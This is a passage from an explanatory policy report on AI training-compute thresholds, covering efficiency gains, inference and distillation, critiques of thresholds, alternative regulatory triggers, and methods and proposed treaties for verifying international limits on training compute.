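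These scores probably exaggerate the improvement. The index gives a lot of weight to recent skills such as using software tools, which hardly anyone was training models for in 2023. The compute estimates also mostly leave out post-training, which counts towards the EU threshold. But DeepSeek would have needed more than 6 × 10^24 FLOP on top of the estimate to reach the threshold, and even then the model would have used a small fraction of Grok 4's compute.

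Compute also affects how the United States treats investment in Chinese AI companies. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, a Treasury rule prohibits certain transactions involving systems above 10^25 FLOP but requires only notification for those above 10^23. On compute alone, such transactions involving DeepSeek-V3 would require only notification.

### Who gains from greater efficiency

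In 2023, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown described two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can afford to build a model with a given capability. The performance effect is that developers, including those with the most compute, can build better models with the compute they already have.

Suppose that one developer can afford 10^24 FLOP and another 5 × 10^26, and that efficiency improves 6-fold a year for both. The smaller developer can match the larger one's current model after:

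log 500 / log 6 ≈ 3.5 years

By then, the larger developer's next model will benefit from the same improvements and will still be trained with 500 times as much compute. Efficiency gains therefore let smaller developers reach existing capabilities, but the biggest spenders keep their lead.

DeepSeek matched Grok 4's score much sooner than this example suggests. Three months of general progress can't explain a 130-fold difference in compute, so most of it must come from differences between the two developers or from what the index measures. xAI may have used its compute inefficiently, and DeepSeek may have learned from other companies' models.

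If new methods work best at large scale, the performance effect is stronger than the example implies. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that frontier developers have gained far more from better algorithms than small developers have. They add that limits on compute, including legal limits, could then also slow algorithmic progress, partly because researchers can't recognise some good ideas until they try them in large runs.

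### Compute used after training

A model's abilities also depend on how much compute it uses to answer. Reasoning models can work on a problem for longer. Their scores on tests such as competition mathematics rise roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens they write, so each equal gain requires several times more compute, as it does in training.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many times. This hundredfold saving is illustrative rather than measured. Epoch AI estimated that early reasoning models saved about tenfold in pre-training compute.

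Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how much people use the model. Suppose the smaller model has 40 billion active parameters. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a 20,000-token answer takes 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP, so the compute saved in training would be enough for about 60 billion answers. A company with hundreds of millions of users could generate that many answers fairly quickly, but a small group with a few hard problems never would.

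Scher makes a similar point about misuse, citing a paper in which language models wrote working cyberattacks for about $24 each, a price that would hardly deter a criminal. The reader who had questioned his data replied that models are not yet capable enough to be catastrophically dangerous, and that the cost of running them matters for the tasks people pay them to do today.

A model trained with less compute can also cost more to use. The Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with about a tenth of the compute it used for Qwen2.5-72B, released less than eight months earlier, and the newer model performed better. But it costs users more to run, because its price per token is about the same and it generates many more tokens.

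Ansari compared the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and the revoked US executive order, along with the emerging British rules, and found that none of them covers inference. The EU does count inference a developer uses to create private training data, but not the compute a model uses to answer its users. A developer can therefore make a model more capable after training without bringing it closer to the threshold.

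### Learning from larger models

Distillation means training one model on the output of another, usually larger, model. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of BERT's training compute, according to Epoch AI. The saving looks smaller if you include the compute used to train BERT, but BERT already existed.

Distillation mainly helps developers catch up, because someone has to train the larger model first. The larger model may have crossed the compute threshold, but the smaller model distilled from it usually won't have, even if it can do nearly the same things.

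New York's legislature tried to address this in the RAISE Act, which, as first signed, also covered models distilled from those above its limits, according to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn. New York has since adopted the definitions in California's law, which does not mention distillation.

### Hooker's critique and the case for a first filter

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are shortsighted. Ansari summarises her paper as arguing that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute doesn't always mean more risk, and that thresholds ignore what developers can do with a model after training. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 that year, he made the related objection that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as large ones.

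Heim and Koessler replied in *Training Compute Thresholds* that Hooker had misunderstood what thresholds are for. In their view, regulators should use a threshold only to choose which models to look at first, and should then base developers' obligations on tests of what those models can do. Compute is practical for this first step because developers can estimate it before training begins, cloud providers can check it without learning trade secrets, and it spares small companies, since large runs are expensive. A developer who uses less compute to evade a threshold also tends to end up with a weaker model.

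Models released since 2025 support this defence for the companies that reach a new level first. The three highest-scoring models in the list by Ho, Denain and colleagues, GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4, all probably used more than 10^25 FLOP, so a filter at that level would have drawn attention to each of them. The result is less clear at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because GPT-5 would be almost exactly at the threshold if it used a fifth of Grok 4's compute.

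Hooker's criticism is right about the companies that follow the leaders. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp reached Grok 4's range on the Intelligence Index with well under half the compute of the EU threshold. Heim and Koessler had expected greater efficiency to gradually weaken the link between compute and risk. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about 25 months. At Scher's median of 16-fold a year, that takes only ten months, which leaves regulators little time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its spread to models below the threshold.

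Their advice to count only pre-training compute is also outdated. They gave it partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to pre-training compute. Apart from one small robotics model, the largest addition they knew of was about 14%. Reinforcement learning has grown since then, so this rule would miss an increasing share of the compute that makes models capable.

A compute threshold is thus a reasonable early warning of new capabilities but a poor way to control their spread. Laws that use one also need a way to cover models below it, such as the European Commission's power to designate individual models.

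### Other ways to decide which models to regulate

| Trigger | When regulators can apply it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | before training, from an estimate | misses efficient models |
| Effective compute | before training, from an estimate | no agreed way to adjust for efficiency |
| Capability tests | once there is a model to test | results depend on how the test is run |
| Spending on training | before training, from a budget | the same money buys more every year |
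| Company revenue | at any time | misses start-ups with few customers |
| Number of users | after release | too late for some risks |

Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators want to know. Heim and Koessler consider them a better measure of risk than compute, but say they are harder to carry out and come too late to serve as a first filter. Scores also vary with the instructions, tools and inference compute the tester gives the model. A single overall score can hide important differences between skills. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their general capability predicted, and worse on one that involved images. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would therefore need tests of hacking ability in particular. Developers can also train specifically for well-known benchmarks, which raises the scores more than the underlying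 ability.

Effective compute multiplies a model's training compute by the efficiency of its methods. In principle, a threshold based on it would cover efficient models that fall below a threshold based on training compute alone. But estimates of one year's efficiency gain range from 1-fold to 50-fold, so a 10^25 FLOP model trained with methods one year newer could count as anything from 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Companies would also dispute which older design to use as the baseline, since the same model can look twice as efficient as one and thousands of times as efficient as another.

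A spending threshold is easier to understand than a compute threshold, but it becomes outdated faster. The RAISE Act originally covered only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million in compute costs. If hardware performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold to 6-fold, the same budget buys about 4.5 to 9 times as much effective compute after one year. Only the improvement in algorithms makes a fixed compute threshold outdated. A spending threshold is still useful for exempting companies that can't afford to comply.

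Regulating companies rather than individual models avoids many of these problems. If a law applied to every general-purpose model from a large developer, it would not matter how the developer divided its compute between pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference, or whether it released a distilled model instead of the original. However, dropping the compute condition from a law like California's would also cover large companies whose models pose little risk. To cover well-funded start-ups with little revenue, the law would also have to take research spending into account.

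Some laws regulate the use of AI instead. Colorado's SB24-205 defines a high-risk system as one that makes, or substantially influences, important decisions about matters such as a person's job, loan or medical care. Regulating use suits harms like discrimination, where a small model can do as much damage as a large one. It does little about someone who uses a general-purpose model to develop a weapon, because that person won't report the use to a regulator.

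Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn criticise compute thresholds for catching some harmless models and missing some dangerous ones, but they also want clear criteria and warn that a test with many qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty. These concerns favour combining a simple compute threshold with later checks. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with capability tests to find the most capable models, and with the number of users to find the most widely used. California will have to consider such changes when its Department of Technology reviews the definition of a frontier model, which SB 53 requires by 1 January 2027.

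## Can limits on training compute be verified?

Laws with compute thresholds rely on developers' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that regulators have no independent technical way to detect a training run that a developer hasn't reported. A national regulator can demand documents and punish a company that lies. But a government that has agreed with a rival to limit training has no such power over the rival's developers, so it needs evidence that doesn't depend on what they report.

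### What outsiders can estimate

Outsiders can estimate a developer's computing capacity fairly well from company accounts, power figures and studies of data centres. Epoch AI's 90% interval for SpaceXAI at the end of 2025 is 551,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents. The interval for Google DeepMind is wider, at 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other work.

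These figures cover everything a developer does, so they reveal little about any one training run. At 35% utilisation, the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could together perform 10^26 FLOP in about two days. Even an exact count of those chips would not show whether the company had trained a model above that limit.

Locating AI chips is harder than counting them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the sites of only 15%. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could trace many of the other chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If these were all as fast as H100s and one owner put them in a single cluster, they could perform 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, six times Grok 4's training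 compute. Chip counts alone can't rule out such a cluster, though it would be very hard to hide.

Satellite images can help identify large data centres because these sites need unusual cooling. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs an array of cooling towers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Smaller sites use more ordinary cooling equipment. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis with the compute each site could perform at 35% utilisation.

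| H100-equivalents | Power | Compute in 100 days (FLOP) | How visible the site is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | 3 × 10^26 | difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | 3 × 10^25 | cooling towers stand out, unless the owner hides them |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | 3 × 10^24 | chillers look like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | 3 × 10^23 | fits in a 12-metre container |

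The evidence for a detection limit of about 10 MW is weak. It comes from one image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its test and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records are similarly ambiguous. Data centres, unlike most commercial buildings, draw nearly constant power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and cold stores. An inspector could check every data centre above 10 MW, since the world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 of them, but there are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Power use also doesn't distinguish AI training from other computing, such as climate simulation, and no published study measures how often inspectors relying on it would confuse the two.

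### Cloud reports, chip registers and location checks

Cloud providers could use their billing records to calculate an upper limit on each customer's training compute. An H100 running at its full 16-bit speed would need about 28 million hours to perform 10^26 FLOP. A customer that has rented fewer H100-hours can't have reached 10^26 FLOP on that provider's chips, unless it used 8-bit numbers, which halve the time.

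A provider can also guess what kind of work a customer is doing without reading the customer's code or data. Classifiers that use signals such as power draw and network traffic have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise as training because much of it consists of inference.

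Reports from cloud providers don't cover companies that train in their own data centres. A developer could also divide its training to stay below reporting limits.

A chip register would cover privately owned hardware as well. Each advanced chip would get an identity number, and its owners would report every move from the factory to its destruction. This is feasible for new chips because so few factories can make them, though China is working to build its own supply. Chips already sold are harder to account for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would have police and intelligence agencies search for them. Scher and colleagues argue that voluntary declarations wouldn't be enough, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

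Location checks could then show whether a registered chip is where its owner claims. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never nearer, and several servers can narrow down its position. One analysis estimated that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The check depends on the key staying secret, and it doesn't show what the chip is computing.

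### Shavit's scheme for checking training runs

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check the training itself in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model from DeepMind. It works roughly as follows:

1. Governments track the supply of specialised AI chips, so that nobody can build up a large stock outside the scheme.
2. During training, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) occasionally takes a snapshot of the model's parameters and computes a hash, a short fingerprint of them. The same parameters always give the same hash, but nobody can practically work back from the hash to the parameters.
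3. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, with enough detail about the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model to repeat parts of it.
4. An inspector picks chips at random and reads their logs.
5. For every hash, the developer must produce a transcript that explains it. A computer cluster that both sides trust repeats parts of the run and checks that they lead from one stored version of the model to the next.
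6. The inspector compares the verified run with the rules, including any limit on its total compute.

Random sampling keeps the number of inspections small. If a forbidden run uses a share p of the chips, a random sample of n chips misses all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The cluster that trained GPT-6 Astra was about 14% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. For a run with that share of the chips:

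(1 − 0.14)^20 ≈ 0.05

A sample of 20 chips would therefore have a 95% chance of including at least one from the run, provided its log contained a snapshot. A run on 1% of the chips would require a sample of about 300.

The fifth step is the difficult one, because a dishonest developer might invent a transcript that passes the check. Honest repetitions can also give slightly different results, since chips don't always add numbers in the same order, so the check has to allow some error. Shavit left designing a provably secure and efficient check to future work. Two years later, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still listed as an open problem how to detect code and data designed to fool such repetitions.

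### Combining several methods

Baker and colleagues recommend using several largely independent methods, so that a cheater has to defeat all of them. Their working paper for the research organisation RAND describes security features inside chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. It also describes three methods that rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying.

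Inspectors could use the sensors to measure a data centre's power use, estimate from it how much computing the site did, and subtract the work the owner has declared. The remainder would be undeclared computing. The estimate would have to be very accurate at a large site. Colossus 2 could perform about 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, so a 10% error could hide a training run almost as large as Grok 4's.

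Chips could also count their own operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a small supervising processor sits with each chip in a tamper-proof box. The processor would attach a "receipt" to its results, stating how much computing went into them. Adding up the receipts behind a finished model would give its training compute. The same hardware could stop a run that reached its limit.

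*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates how ready such methods are. It rates a method "near-term" if the method needs engineering but no basic research, and "needs research" if no working prototype exists.

| Method | What it shows | What it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider records | chip-hours per customer | a duty to report | usable now |
| On-site inspection | what hardware is present | access and trained staff | usable now |
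| Customer identity checks | who rents the chips | cooperation between providers | near-term |
| Chip register | who holds each chip | tracking from the factory | near-term |
| Location checks | roughly where a chip is | a secret key in the chip, and servers | near-term |
| Shavit's training logs | how a model was trained | new firmware, stored transcripts, a trusted cluster | needs research |
| Operation counters in chips | total training compute | secure new or adapted hardware | needs research |

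The methods that could show whether a run exceeded a FLOP limit are therefore the least mature. According to one estimate in the same paper, hardware controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chipmakers started at the end of 2026, the counters would come into general use between about 2032 and 2034.

### Proposed international limits

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for governing AI internationally, four of which set compute limits. The four are the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre.

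| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring from (FLOP) | Ban compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 1/500 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given | 1/50 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 2× |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 2× |

A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would require new models to use less training compute than some existing ones. GPT-4 used about 21 times the limit, and even DeepSeek-R1, at roughly 4 × 10^24, would exceed it. Developers could keep running existing models, but the largest new ones would fall between GPT-3 and GPT-4 in training compute. Scher and colleagues chose such a low limit because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and they expect better methods to make models of any given size more capable by the time a treaty takes effect.

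The proposed treaty would also require owners to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. At 35% utilisation, 16 H100s would take almost six years to perform 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for the ban, but only three weeks to perform 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for monitoring. The chip limit is therefore much better at preventing banned training runs than at preventing unmonitored runs above the lower threshold.

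The ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP would also halt the trend, since GPT-4 used about twice that much compute. It's less clear that everyone who proposed it intends a ban. Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10^25 FLOP as an example of an "initial ceiling" above which a run would face closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap, who co-wrote that paper and a later one, lists it as a ban in the later one.

In terms of total compute alone, the 10^27 limits would hold the largest training runs near their present size. The limit that Miotti and colleagues published in April 2025 was twice the compute of Grok 3, the largest known run at the time. GPT-6 Astra may already have reached that limit.

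Both proposals also limit computing speed, which could matter more than their limits on total compute. Miotti and colleagues would ban speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s, and Aguirre would ban speeds above 10^20. If these limits refer to a cluster's peak speed at 16-bit arithmetic, they equal about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile training run is 8.6 months. At 35% utilisation, a run of that length would then reach only about 8 × 10^25 FLOP under the stricter limit, a sixth of Grok 4's compute, and 8 × 10^26 under Aguirre's. The proposal by Miotti and colleagues would therefore also cut the largest runs sharply, despite its high FLOP limit.

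A ban with a higher compute threshold is also easier to verify. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could exceed 10^24 FLOP in about a month, and satellites would probably not recognise it. Even 100,000 H100s would need 11 months to exceed 10^27 FLOP, and a site that large is difficult to conceal. Baker and colleagues designed their verification methods for work that occupies thousands of chips for months, which is a few times 10^24 FLOP or more. The monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP is far below that.

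### The 2026 letter on pacing development

Some people who build frontier models now want governments to prepare for a slowdown. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. It had 1,324 signatures when Willison (2026) wrote about it, including those of Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

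The signatories gave as a reason that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, according to the text in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have both endorsed the letter. Its central request contains no limit on training compute and does not call for an immediate slowdown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the aim as having the tools ready in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary.

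### Secrecy, cost and refusal

Developers have good reason to worry that inspections could help a rival government copy a finished model, which can be very valuable. Shavit's scheme reduces this risk because the logs contain only hashes and the detailed checks run on a cluster that both sides trust. But somebody has to build that cluster and secure it against both governments, since either may want to steal from it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible, so a treaty would have to compromise on at least one of them.

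The equipment need not be very expensive. One design for licence controls would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. Inspection costs depend more on the limit, because more people and companies can break a lower limit, and inspectors then have to watch more sites. Scher and colleagues also accept much larger losses, including useful AI abilities and the American lead. They consider these losses justified because they think superintelligence could cause human extinction. Governments that doubt this danger therefore have little reason to accept the treaty.

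Immature hardware is a serious obstacle to a treaty that relies on chips to verify how they are used. Nvidia's H100 already has features that can prove which software is running, but the versions *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* assessed worked on only one chip at a time, while frontier training uses many thousands. Similar features in ordinary processors have repeatedly had security flaws. The paper proposes aiming for hardware that shows evidence of tampering, an approach nuclear inspectors also use, instead of hardware that nobody can break. Scher and colleagues would begin by stationing inspectors permanently at the data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten add that inspectors can have a monitored site's power cut off if they remain unsure what it is doing.

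A state can still refuse to take part. Many governments would object to chips that a foreign authority could switch off, particularly while the United States dominates chip design. One proposal would require several governments to consent before anyone could disable a chip, but nobody has worked out the details. Scher and colleagues would start with the United States and China, let each verify the other independently, and pressure the remaining countries through export controls and sanctions. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

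They also concede that neither government is worried enough to sign today, and propose starting with measures that build confidence and transparency. Baker and colleagues point out that rivals have cooperated quickly after a shock such as the Cuban Missile Crisis. Even if governments reach an agreement, inspection can only reveal a violation. If a government openly breaks the agreement, the others have to decide whether to respond with sanctions or something stronger, and whether to keep limiting their own training.

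### Limits that would have to keep falling

Better methods steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so a fixed limit permits more capable models every year. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel adjust the limit regularly. The panel could lower it whenever a model reached a known level of performance on a broad set of tests with less compute than before.

But a lower limit is harder to enforce. If the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, a model that takes 10,000 H100s to train today would take about 1,000 in two years, even without faster chips. Satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 H100s, but a site with 1,000 looks like an ordinary building. In a little over four years, a model as capable as one trained with 10^24 FLOP today would need less than 10^22, and its developer would not have to report it to anyone.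 If operation counters are not widespread until 2032, the compute needed would have fallen about 400-fold by then. Lowering the limits to match would also affect many harmless academic and business projects.

For this reason, Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research on more efficient training. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, so governments could check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. They acknowledge that banning research is normally a bad idea, and a ban would be harder to verify than a limit on chips, because ideas can't be detected by measuring power use. But if efficiency keeps improving, they expect ordinary consumer computers will eventually be able to train dangerous models. They doubt anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.
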